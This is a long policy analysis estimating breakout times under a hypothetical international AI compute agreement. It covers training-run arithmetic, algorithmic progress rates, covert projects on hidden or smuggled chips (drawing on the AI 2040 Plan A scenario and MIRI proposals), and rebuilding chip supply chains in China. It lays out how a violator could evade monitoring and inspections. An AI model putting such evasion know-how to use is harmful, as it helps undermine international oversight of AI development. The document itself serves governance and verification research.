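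A violator could train a model like Grok 4 with less than a gigawatt of power. Building a site like Colossus 1 would take 131 days and training on it at 40% utilisation would take another 145, or 276 in total. Colossus 2 had its first 278,000 H100-equivalents by about 19 October 2025, after 233 days. Training on those would take 52 days, or 285 in total. The larger site saves no time on this run, but a run ten times as large would take about two years there, including construction, and more than four at the smaller site. A violator could shorten either schedule by starting training on the first chips and adding others as they arrive, which Epoch AI thinks is possible with some engineering effort.

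Having to build a site adds roughly four to eight months for a company that can build as fast as xAI did, and probably more for anyone else. This estimate assumes the site is built openly. Concealing the chips and their power supply would add further delays.

### How algorithmic progress shortens the run

The FLOP total in the formula falls over time as researchers find better model designs, training methods and data. Specialists disagree widely about the speed of this algorithmic progress.

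The most cited estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who found that the compute needed in pretraining fell by about 3x a year between 2012 and 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2–6x. For models from 2023 to 2025, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) arrives at 16–60x. The effect on the 145-day example, with the same 100,000 chips, would be:

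| Yearly reduction in FLOP | Run after one year | Run after two years | FLOP needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 48 days | 16 days | 5.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 6x | 24 days | 4 days | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 16x | 9 days | 14 hours | 2.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 60x | 2.4 days | 58 minutes | 1.4 × 10²³ |

If the compute needed to match a given model fell 60-fold a year, a run equivalent to Grok 4 would fall well below the draft agreement's limit within two years. *The Closing Window* (2026), which cites a range of 3–60x a year, warns that regulators would have to keep lowering such limits and that dangerous training could eventually fit on small, unmonitored clusters.

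The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. The 3x estimate covers only pretraining, while MIRI's includes post-training, which improved dramatically after 2023 as developers taught models to reason. MIRI also measures catch-up, meaning how little compute a developer needs to reach a capability level that others may have already reached. It fits a line through the models that used their training compute most efficiently. Some developers of those models could learn from stronger models, through distillation or other means, but a violator trying to go beyond the frontier could not.

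Benchmarks can also mislead, because a developer can train a small model to do well on particular tests without making it equally capable elsewhere. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* thought 16–26x a year was a plausible or slightly high estimate of how fast the cost of reaching a benchmark score falls, but an overestimate of algorithmic progress. MIRI's author expected at least one known weakness in the data to bias the estimate downward.

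Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to reduce the dependence on any single test. They fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to one equation:

score = σ(slope × (model's capability − benchmark's difficulty))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%, and a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. This puts every model on one scale, so researchers can compare the compute behind models that reached the same level in different years. The resulting estimates of algorithmic progress were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. The method assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability, which its developers acknowledge is not true. For instance, they found that Anthropic's Claude models did better at programming and worse on a test with images than the equation predicted.

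A yearly rate may also be the wrong way to describe algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many of the measured gains come from training at larger scale. Two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023: the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help large runs more than small ones. Because the compute used to train notable models grew by about 4x a year over the longer record, gains from scale looked like steady progress over time. If this is right, a violator with a small cluster can't count on the same improvement as a frontier developer, and progress would slow if an agreement stopped runs from growing.

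Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* still finds that nearly all the evidence points to improvement of several times a year, and possibly ten times or more. But it adds that changing some of the statistical assumptions could shift some estimates by nearly a factor of ten, and that most of the gain might come from better data. The agreement around 3–4x is also weaker than it looks, because one of the three estimates in that range listed in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

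Planners can reasonably use 3x a year as a lower figure and 10x as a precaution. The bottom row of the table is more useful as a warning against extrapolating from a short trend than as a forecast. If most of the gain comes from data, a violator with the best datasets would have a large advantage over one that knows only the published methods.

Algorithmic progress also affects when a violator should start. Suppose methods and hardware together improve at a continuous rate g. A run that must end on a fixed date can start early with poor methods or late with good ones, and what it achieves is proportional to its length T multiplied by e^(−gT). This product is greatest when T = 1/g. With algorithms improving by 3x a year and computing power per dollar by 1.35x, g is ln(3 × 1.35), or about 1.4, and the best length is 8.6 months. This is Epoch AI's median estimate for the longest run that makes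 economic sense.

A violator with 16 H100s could use the same reasoning. If the compute needed for its five-year run fell by 3x a year, it would finish soonest by waiting about 18 months and then training for 11. That would take about two and a half years in total, half as long as starting at once. Waiting would help only if research continued somewhere and the violator had access to the improved methods.

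### Whether AI speeds up AI research

Most of these estimates cover years when people did nearly all the research. If AI systems take over much of that work, the violator could prepare faster, and the FLOP it needs could also fall faster.

There is some evidence that AI is already speeding up AI development. MIRI refers to anecdotal evidence of a significant speedup inside the leading companies, and notes that OpenAI plans to have a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. That plan is not evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do now. RSI Arena, the experiment in which AI agents post-trained an Nvidia model, is better evidence that AI can already do a substantial part of one stage of development, but it did not measure how much time the agents would save a skilled team on a new model.

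The long-run data show little sign of an acceleration before 2026. Ho and colleagues designed their scale partly to detect one, and found that the best models had improved in a roughly straight line, by about 0.55 units a year, which is similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Developers increased their training compute by about 5x a year over much of the same period, so even this steady pace required rapidly growing resources. The data end in late 2025, so the pace may have quickened since then.

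The spending figures from Denain and Wu are another reason for doubt. Researchers run so many experiments that the experiments cost more than the final training runs, and an AI system that thinks of new experiments ten times faster still has to wait for chips to run them. But extra compute did not help the agents in RSI Arena, so skill mattered more than extra chips, at least for that task.

Suppose development takes 12 months: three of staff work, four of waiting for experiments and five for the final run. An AI system that does the staff's work ten times faster would cut the total to 9.3 months. If it also chose experiments well enough to halve the number needed, the total would fall to 7.3 months. If its discoveries then halved the FLOP needed for the final run, the total would be 4.8 months. Faster staff work alone saves less than a quarter of the time. Most of the saving comes from better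 choice of experiments and more efficient training methods, which neither RSI Arena nor the anecdotes from inside companies measure.

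## Running a covert project on undeclared chips

A covert project trains its models the same way as an open breakout, but it can use only chips that the other parties don't know about. It is also short of people. MIRI puts the technical staff of the leading AI companies at around 5,000, and notes a common belief that only a few hundred are critical to frontier work. A secret project would struggle to hire many of these people without anyone noticing. Its staff can't openly discuss problems with outsiders, and they can't rely on the best commercial AI systems if inspectors are monitoring what people use them for.

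The most detailed estimate of the resulting delay comes from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the group as a nonprofit research foundation and its proposal as a way to delay superintelligence until 2040. Plan A presents its recommendation as a story that follows an agreement between the United States and China year by year. A supplement on covert projects estimates how well either side could cheat. Its numbers are the group's forecasts, since nobody has run such a regime.

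### The agreement in Plan A

The agreement begins in 2029, about a year before the group would otherwise expect superintelligence. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario but whom the group does not list as a co-author, describes the agreement in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them into licensed data centres. Each side's auditors could inspect the other's data centres. Companies would keep training models there under a ceiling that both governments raised together. In the mid-2030s, when AI systems had reached the level of the best human experts, the governments would stop raising the ceiling while researchers worked on making superintelligence safe.

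Developers would also have to publish their research. That would help each government see what the other's companies are doing, but it would also let a covert project copy their methods. Plan A therefore restricts improvements in algorithms and raises the ceiling mainly by adding chips, which a covert project can't copy.

### How many chips could stay hidden

Most AI chips are hard to hide. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast about the plan, say about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that their owners could declare. Alexander says investigators could trace the remaining chips through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. He reports that the AI Futures Project expects to locate 98.5% of existing chips, which would leave 1.5% hidden.

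Alexander first applies the 1.5% to all existing chips, but later says that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5% of China's chips under inspection. Since China has only a small part of the world's chips, the hidden stock would be much smaller if the 1.5% applies only to China's.

The supplement's wording suggests that the figure is a share of the world total. A reader quotes it in the comments on the group's follow-up post, *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026). The supplement estimates that a competent Chinese effort, beginning a year before the agreement, could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation". The group thinks there is an 80% chance that the true figure is in that range. Alexander's 1.5% is just above the top of it.

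The same reader gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents. A reply on the group's behalf notes that this figure does not account for detection. Elsewhere the group says one branch of the scenario assumes a hidden stock of about 500,000, when the world has about 200 million.

To compare these figures with Alexander's second reading, one needs China's share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate of chip smuggling, implies that it was about 9% at the end of 2025. If that share and the world total of 200 million both apply when the agreement begins, the figures compare as follows:

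| Figure | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Supplement's 80% range | 200,000 to 2.8 million | 0.1–1.4% |
| Supplement's median | 1.5 million | 0.75% |
| One branch of the scenario | 500,000 | 0.25% |
| 1.5% of all chips | 3 million | 1.5% |
| 1.5% of China's chips | 270,000 | 0.14% |

So the published figures are compatible if the 1.5% is a rounded upper bound on a share of the world total. But Alexander's reassurance about China doesn't follow from that bound. If China had 9% of the world's chips and hid 1.4% of the world total, inspectors would have found only about 84% of China's chips. The 500,000 is also a poor planning figure, because it is an assumption in a story and only a third of the median. A plan with a safety margin would start from 1.5 million or more.

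### How slowly the hidden project would progress

The AI Futures Project's best guess is that cutting research compute tenfold would slow an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI) by a factor of six, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. In a comment under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the group says a covert project would have about 30 times less compute than a single leading company had before the agreement. The 500,000 chips in the scenario's branch are 1/400 of the world's total.

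If the same relationship holds for larger cuts, the slowdown for a project with 30 times less compute is:

6^(log₁₀ 30) ≈ 14

Progress that would have taken a leading company one year would take the covert project 14 years, or between about 6 and 22 years across the group's range. The 14-year figure fits Alexander's report that the group expects a hidden project to need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage, but both numbers come from the same team, so neither independently confirms the other. At the low end, the project would finish around 2035, well before the agreement is due to end.

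The slowdown multiplies the time the leading companies still need to reach the dangerous threshold when the agreement begins. If they needed only three more months, a covert project starting from the same point would need 3.5 years instead of 14. The group acknowledges that covert projects become much more worrying if governments wait until an intelligence explosion is well under way.

The member who commented puts the chance of a covert project reaching "TED-AI" (top-expert-dominating AI) undetected before 2040 at around 10%, and the chance of the agreement collapsing or seriously weakening by then at roughly 50%. The group considers politics a greater danger than covert projects. It also expects better verification to have ruled out covert projects by 2040, partly through reliable lie detectors and ways of auditing AI systems without exposing private data. Governments would first have to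 develop these tools, but the group thinks they would very likely detect a project with 500,000 chips even without them.

According to the follow-up post, members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects, and most of their uncertainty about the sixfold slowdown comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now. Other modelling suggests that losing compute may cause a shorter delay. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* considers countries destroying each other's chips, and finds that even extensive attacks on compute alone would delay AI by only a handful of years. The two results don't directly conflict, because a country under attack can buy or make new chips, while a covert project would have to get them past the inspectors. But the covert estimate depends on inspectors being able to keep new chips from the project for more than a decade.

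### What smuggling into China suggests

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and the smuggling that followed is the best available evidence on how many chips can escape government control. Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's total compute and 3% of the world's.

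Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI estimated the number from both ends of the trade. At the export end, it added up allegations from indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then scaled the result up to include undiscovered smuggling, assuming that known cases are about a quarter of the total. That assumption is based partly on detection rates for comparable offenses, which are 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. The median estimate from this method is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

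At the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sold. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips, which gives nearly 120,000 chips. Epoch AI also allowed for buyers who arrange their own imports, which it thinks account for about a fifth of the trade. It used separate assumptions for 2025, and its median estimate for the two years combined is 700,000 H100-equivalents.

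Epoch AI ran each calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs and averaged the results, giving more weight to the export side. It notes that averaging narrows the final range, so the combined estimate looks more precise than either of its parts. The detection rate affects the estimate most and has the least evidence behind it. Epoch AI puts the rate at 10–80% in the main text and 10–60% in a note, and a rate of 10% would imply several times as much smuggling as one of 60%.

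Two cases account for almost 90% of the 282,000: an indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro, and press reports about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Most of the allegations remain unproven in court. An estimate by the newsletter ChinaTalk, 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, is close to Epoch AI's, but the two aren't independent. ChinaTalk's builds on an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which also supplied much of Epoch AI's model of the Chinese market.

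Epoch AI's median for smuggled chips is close to the 500,000 hidden chips in Plan A's branch, but smuggled chips are not necessarily hidden. Reselling them is legal inside China, and many may be in ordinary data centres that China would declare under an agreement. The Chinese government could also hide chips that its own factories made or that it imported legally. The similarity between the two figures shows only that several hundred thousand is a realistic number of chips to move against the wishes of a major government.

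Smuggled chips' share of the world's stock is more informative than their total. The chips smuggled by the end of 2025 were about 3% of the stock, twice the top of Plan A's range. If the stock grows to 200 million H100-equivalents by 2029, those chips will be 0.33% of it, even if every one still works, so a violator that acquires no more would fall behind. But if smugglers maintained their 3% share until then, they would have about six million H100-equivalents, four times the supplement's median. Plan A's low estimate depends on the United States enforcing its controls much better than it did in 2024 and 2025, and the supplement assumes "competent US execution".

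A national total also overstates how many chips one project can use. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that concentrated computing power matters more than the number of chips in a country. It projects that a single frontier model will require millions of chips by 2030 if current trends continue. Half a million chips spread among hundreds of owners could not support a frontier project until someone brought them under common control.

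### What 500,000 chips could do in a year

Suppose a government does assemble 500,000 H100-equivalents in secret and can keep them all running. With the training-time formula and the same 40% utilisation as before, a year's work comes to:

500,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

That is about 13 times the estimate for Grok 4 and 6,300 times the limit on a training run in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. Even 10,000 chips, MIRI's lowest guess for how many would escape monitoring, would provide 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, or 130 times that limit.

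The raw total overstates what the project could train, because it can't use all its compute on one successful run. If only a tenth went to the final model, as in OpenAI's 2024 spending, the project could train one model slightly larger than Grok 4 each year with its 500,000 chips. In Plan A's scenario, the leading companies would already have had about 30 times as much compute before the agreement, so repeating a run from 2025 would not bring the violator near their level.

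Nobody knows how much compute the dangerous threshold requires, either. One commenter on Plan A uses a figure from *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by the same group, in which a fictional company develops its most advanced system with 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The hidden chips could perform that many operations in a little over six years. A real project might need several times more compute, or much less if it obtained better methods, so a planner can't rule out success from the chip count alone.

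### Leaked algorithms and cheaper training

Better algorithms could offset much of a covert project's compute disadvantage. Suppose the project has 30 times less compute than the old leaders but can read all published research. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given model by 3x a year, the project can match the leaders' earlier training runs after about three years. At 10x a year, it needs about 18 months. If the agreement slowed progress to 1.3x a year, the project would need about 13 years. So the estimate of more than a decade depends on restricting algorithms as well as on finding chips.

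In a passage of the scenario that *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes, companies come close to a breakthrough in continual learning, which would let a model learn on the job from small amounts of data. Because all research is public, the news spreads around the world at once, and the scenario describes the breakthrough as potentially "a huge gift" to covert projects. The AI Futures Project accepts that nobody could take back such a discovery. It wants regulators to favour improvements that are harder to copy, such as large collections of training problems, software designed for particular hardware and methods that need a lot of compute.

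This would not stop a violator from inventing forbidden methods itself. MIRI cites early research finding that about two thirds of the AI innovations examined took less computing power to develop and test than 16 H100s provide. A project with 500,000 chips would have ample capacity for such experiments. But researchers often need far more compute to test whether an idea still works in a large model.

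A reader of the follow-up post suggests that a covert project might discover a brain-like design that needs far less computing power than today's methods. The reader estimates that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the peak speed of one H100, so a hidden stock of 1.5 million chips would have the raw processing power of at least 1.5 million brains. A member of the AI Futures Project replies to a similar objection that such sudden improvements are rare, and that people have long thought about brain-like designs without success. This is a fair reason to think a breakthrough unlikely in any particular year, but a weaker reason to think one unlikely over a decade, especially if the covert project has AI researchers of its own.

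Alexander concedes that the approach can work only for a limited time because training is getting cheaper. Once a university's computers can train a dangerous model, two countries that distrust each other could no longer verify an agreement. He thinks that point is a few decades away at most. Plan A proposes using that time to solve the safety problem, on the assumption that training will keep getting cheaper.

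Chips that a government hides in advance are harder to deal with, because inspectors can watch production only after the agreement begins. The supplement's estimate allows for one year of preparation. A government that started earlier could presumably hide more, and the smuggling figures show that an illicit trade already exists. The group proposes beginning as soon as possible and has asked for research on steps governments and companies could take now. It also relies on finding the project later, when the chips are in use.

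Stolen weights would shorten the covert project's work more directly. All the estimates of its slow progress assume that it must develop its own models, while the legal companies are training better ones every year. In the scenario, the governments resume raising the ceiling in January 2030 because they have become confident they can prevent theft. According to the follow-up post, they could stay paused without that confidence, but the plan needs them to agree eventually on whether theft can be prevented. The post also lists the gains from distillation among the problems that need more work.

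### Whether governments could deter a covert project

MIRI thinks a ban on superintelligence can survive some hidden chips if cheating is likely to fail and the punishment is severe. One of its researchers guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. He expects the number to fall as chips break down, though he knows of no good estimate of how long that takes. Under MIRI's proposal, which would halt frontier development entirely, these chips could matter more than under Plan A, because nobody would be legally building stronger AI systems to stay ahead of the violator.

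MIRI's other means of control is monitoring researchers. The same writer's rough guess is that if the 500 most important people stopped working on frontier algorithms, progress would fall to about a third of its current rate. Governments could keep track of 500 people fairly easily. This safeguard weakens as AI systems take over the research, which is one of MIRI's main stated reasons for wanting an agreement soon.

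MIRI proposes punishing a violator first with diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions and, if those fail, going as far as destroying its AI infrastructure. It argues that leaders who believed superintelligence would probably kill everyone would make such threats in earnest and would accept very intrusive inspections. It calls this "verification at gunpoint".

Such threats are more effective because a covert project is slow. Suppose inspectors have a 20% chance each year of discovering it. They would have a 96% chance of finding a 14-year project before it finished, but only a 54% chance if it took 3.5 years. Real detection rates would not be constant, and a government that survived the first inspections might become better at avoiding them. Still, the comparison shows why the head start at the beginning of the agreement matters so much for deterrence.

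The argument is weakest where governments disagree about the danger. A leader who shares MIRI's view has little reason to build superintelligence in secret, since it would probably kill that leader too. Threats are needed mainly to deter a leader who expects to control it. That leader may also expect a decisive military advantage, and might accept a high risk of punishment to get it. MIRI's case is therefore stronger if the agreement also persuades its members that building superintelligence would be a disaster for them.

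As a halt continued, governments would know less and less about what a hidden project could have achieved. A MIRI researcher discusses having an international authority run a closely supervised project with only as many chips as it thinks a violator has. This would replace some of the guesswork about covert breakout time with a measurement. But if the estimate of the violator's progress was too low, the authority might build the dangerous system itself. The researcher compares the idea both to ordinary security testing and to chasing "a ghost off of a cliff", and has not decided which comparison fits better.

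## Rebuilding a chip supply chain

A violator that has too few chips and cannot buy more has to make them. This is the slowest way to break an AI agreement, but the time it takes depends on what the violator starts with. A violator whose factories were merely closed might have new chips within a year, while one that has to redevelop the most advanced production machines might need two decades. These figures are based on construction records, company roadmaps and China's efforts to make AI chips without foreign suppliers.

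### From design to volume production

An AI chip combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies them with data. Someone has to design the chip before a factory, or fab, can make it. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* refers to a "typical multiyear AI chip development timeline", but it also describes a shortcut Nvidia took after the United States restricted exports in 2022. Nvidia blew fuses on finished A100 chips to slow their connections, which made them legal to export.

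A violator with an existing design can skip most of this stage, though it may have to adapt the design to its own fabs. TSMC reportedly made many of the logic dies for Huawei's 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C. The next chip, the Ascend 950, depends much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. Epoch AI notes that Huawei shrank each logic die from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, probably because large dies are more likely to have defects when the manufacturing process is less mature.

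The fab then needs lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon wafers. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. ASML took 18 years to go from its first demonstration in 2001 to commercial machines in 2019, according to IO+'s *China's all-or-nothing race for chip independence*. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can still make useful AI chips if the fab exposes each layer several times, but this is slower and costs more. SMIC's best process in mass production fits only half as many transistors into the same area as the TSMC process Nvidia uses for its newest chips.

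Fab construction times are the best-documented part of the chain. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) analysed 635 new fabs from 1990 to 2020 and found that they took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. The table shows VerWey's figures for 2010–2020 next to estimates from the construction company Exyte, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*.

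| Location | Start of construction to production (VerWey) | Including permits and design (Exyte) |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 642 days (21 months) | 19 months |
| China | 675 days (22 months) | not given |
| United States | 918 days (30 months) | 38 months |

Exyte's estimate for Taiwan covers more of the work than VerWey's average and is still shorter, so it probably describes a fast project. According to Semiconductor Digest, Exyte's executive gave the example of a single very large fab that took about 20 months. Exyte blames the slow American pace on permits and on builders who don't work around the clock, both of which a government in a hurry could change.

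Memory needs its own production lines. HBM consists of stacked memory dies, and China is only beginning to make it in quantity. Epoch AI uses estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which expects CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, to increase its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. This expansion would take three years even though CXMT already knew how to make ordinary memory.

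Packaging joins the memory to the logic dies on a very densely wired base. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* cites JP Morgan analysts' estimate that SMIC takes about six months to turn a wafer into chips, and that packaging and assembly take another two. Epoch AI assumes five months in all. Both figures are for production lines that already work.

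Making enough chips also takes time, because one frontier training run needs many of them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. At that rate, a violator would need about seven months to produce 500,000.

A government can design the chip, build the fab and the memory plant, and obtain lithography machines at the same time. But it can't process wafers until it has installed the machines, and it can't package a chip until it has both logic and memory.

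| Stage | Best case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | existing design | several years, during the work on lithography |
| Lithography machines | already available | 18 years |
| Fab | 21 months | 38 months, during the work on lithography |
| High-bandwidth memory | plant built alongside the fab | three years of expansion |
| Wafer to packaged chip | 5 months | 8 months |
| Volume production | 7 months | during the expansion of memory |
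| Total | 33 months | about 22 years |

The best case optimistically assumes that a memory plant takes no longer to build than a fab and that the new factories immediately match Huawei's output. The slow case assumes that the violator insists on EUV and takes as long to develop it as ASML did. A violator that settled for DUV could finish much sooner. The training run would add only about a month to either total if the violator had 500,000 chips and the data centre was ready.

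### What China can produce

China is the closest real example of a state that has to build its own chip supply. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Those chips would have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, had forecast that Huawei would reach 4% of Nvidia's total.

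Most of Huawei's chips don't use Chinese HBM:

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled HBM |

Epoch AI expects the foreign stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could make the 240,000 chips in the third row. Each has about half the processing power of an H100, so together they amount to 120,000 H100-equivalents. That is enough to repeat the Grok 4 training run in about four months at 40% utilisation.

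Huawei's chips might not achieve that utilisation. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model on them but couldn't complete the run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. According to the Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*, Huawei has since brought its next chip forward by several months, to early 2027, and DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, though to run its models rather than train them.

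Memory limits Huawei's AI chip production more than logic dies do. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 80,000 in 2027, and calculates that using all of it for Ascend chips would yield tens of millions of dies a year. But using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could make around one million H100-equivalents in 2028, or about 1% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI thinks Huawei could make 12 to 18 million in 2030 under optimistic assumptions about new memory plants.

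The comparison with Nvidia matters less for breakout than for commercial competition. If an agreement has stopped everyone else, the violator needs only enough chips to reach the dangerous threshold.

Outsiders have also disagreed widely about how many AI chips China makes. The US House Select Committee on the CCP cites an official estimate that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, a quarter of Epoch AI's figure. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%* reports that all Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million. Foreign components may explain part of the difference, since Huawei's 2025 production relied heavily on logic dies and memory from abroad. Still, with estimates of one large company's output differing fourfold, any breakout estimate based on national production would be uncertain.

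Even the chips with Chinese memory depend on foreign equipment. According to the House committee, China spent $38 billion on equipment and services from the major foreign suppliers in 2024, and its share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024. China has therefore already bought the machines it would need for a best-case breakout. But it still needs parts and repairs for them, so a complete cutoff could reduce its output over time.

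Li (2026) reports in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that China has begun producing its own advanced DUV machines for limited commercial use. Analysts think China will need several more years to match ASML in volume production, according to a Taiwanese report by 田, *美禁令催出「中國版輝達」*.

### When China might have an EUV machine

TrendForce (2025), citing a Reuters investigation, reports that China finished a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. The machine generates EUV light but had not made a working chip by the time of the report. The government wants it to produce working chips by 2028, but Reuters' sources consider 2030 more realistic. If 2030 is right, the step from prototype to working chips will take about five years. A three-year expansion like CXMT's would bring the total to about eight years.

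TechRepublic's *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’* reports that the project's engineers salvage parts from older machines and buy others second-hand through middlemen. A violator might not have these sources. The engineers have trouble copying the mirrors, which only the German company Zeiss can make precisely enough.

Other Chinese companies are working on the light source, which is only one part of the machine. Langdao Silex, a Shanghai startup, has demonstrated a 15-watt source and promises a commercial version in three to five years. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* compares it with Western sources that reached about 10 watts in 2007 and 40 in 2013. If Langdao Silex followed ASML's timetable, it would be six to 12 years from commercial machines. *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026), a Russian report from November, describes another prototype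 source, from EUVIC Optics. The company's head says customers can already use it to inspect chips and develop light-sensitive coatings, but a production machine is still far off.

Outside experts are more pessimistic than the companies and doubt that China will develop a viable machine within the next decade (Jo 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in South Korea, thinks the announcements may be partly meant to persuade Washington that its export restrictions are pointless. The forecasts are also about different achievements. A prototype that prints a few working chips in 2030 would meet the government's target, but the experts mean a machine that a commercial fab could use. A violator could tolerate high costs and many defective chips, but it would still need hundreds of thousands of good ones.

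Huawei says that by 2031 it can make chips equivalent to those from a 1.4-nanometre process without EUV, by stacking layers of logic (Fortune, *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC*, 2026). TSMC plans to mass-produce chips of that class in 2028. If Huawei's method works, an agreement that controlled only EUV machines would restrain a violator less than the slow case suggests.

### Cut off, closed or dismantled

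If a state cut off from imports still has working fabs, its breakout time is mostly the time it takes to accumulate chips. At Huawei's total output for 2026, accumulating 500,000 H100-equivalents would take seven months. With only Chinese HBM, production would start at about 120,000 a year and reach a million in 2028, so the same stock would take roughly two years. A state without fabs would need 33 months in the best case, and probably longer.

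If an agreement closes the fabs but preserves them, the violator has to restart the machines, check that they still work together and begin processing wafers, but it doesn't have to build anything. Even an unplanned stop of a few days can have lasting effects. VerWey notes that a power failure in Texas in February 2021 closed three companies' fabs for several weeks and cost Samsung alone over $270 million. Years of closure would presumably do more damage. According to Semiconductor Digest, a large fab can contain 2,000 production machines, each with around 50 connections for power, gases, water and other supplies.

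Three things would speed up a restart:

- **Knowledge.** Engineers who keep the settings for each production step don't have to rediscover them by trial and error.
- **Spare parts.** According to the House committee, advanced machines need constant repairs, replacement parts and software updates. Chinese fabs have nevertheless used second-hand components and independent engineers to upgrade old ASML machines well enough to keep making 7-nanometre chips.
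- **Trained staff.** Written instructions don't include everything an experienced team knows. TrendForce reports that former ASML engineers helped with China's EUV prototype, so people who have changed employers can still bring their skills to a new project.

If a restart takes between one month and a year, and the first batch takes another five to eight months, the first new chips would arrive after six to 20 months. The restart time is a guess, because the Texas fabs had staff and suppliers waiting, which a violator might not. A state that kept its engineers employed on ordinary chips and had a full stock of parts could expect to be near the lower end of the range. If its engineers had retired and its machines had been stripped, it might be no faster than a state building a new fab.

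Dismantling would mean destroying the advanced fabs, the lithography machines and the equipment for making more of them, and moving the engineers to other work. China's progress would then be a poor guide to how fast a violator could rebuild, because there would be no old ASML machines to salvage and no second-hand market. ASML's 18 years may overstate the time needed, because its engineers had to find out whether EUV could work at all, and a violator would know that it does and roughly how. The violator could also begin with DUV. A rebuild could plausibly take from eight years to more than twenty, but nobody has tried one under these conditions.

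### How long existing chips would last

If production stopped, the chips already in use would gradually fail. While training its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded roughly 200 interruptions in 54 days from faulty chips or their memory. If each fault had permanently destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost 8 or 9% of these chips a year. The true rate was probably lower, because operators can often reset or repair a chip. But they were new, and 54 days is too short to measure how the rate changes with age.

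If a hidden stock of 500,000 chips lost 9% a year, it would shrink to about 310,000 after five years and 195,000 after ten. At 40% utilisation, it could still perform about 4 × 10²⁸ operations over those ten years. A more pessimistic guess is that most chips fail after about five years of heavy use, in which case the project would end much sooner unless it had kept unused spares.

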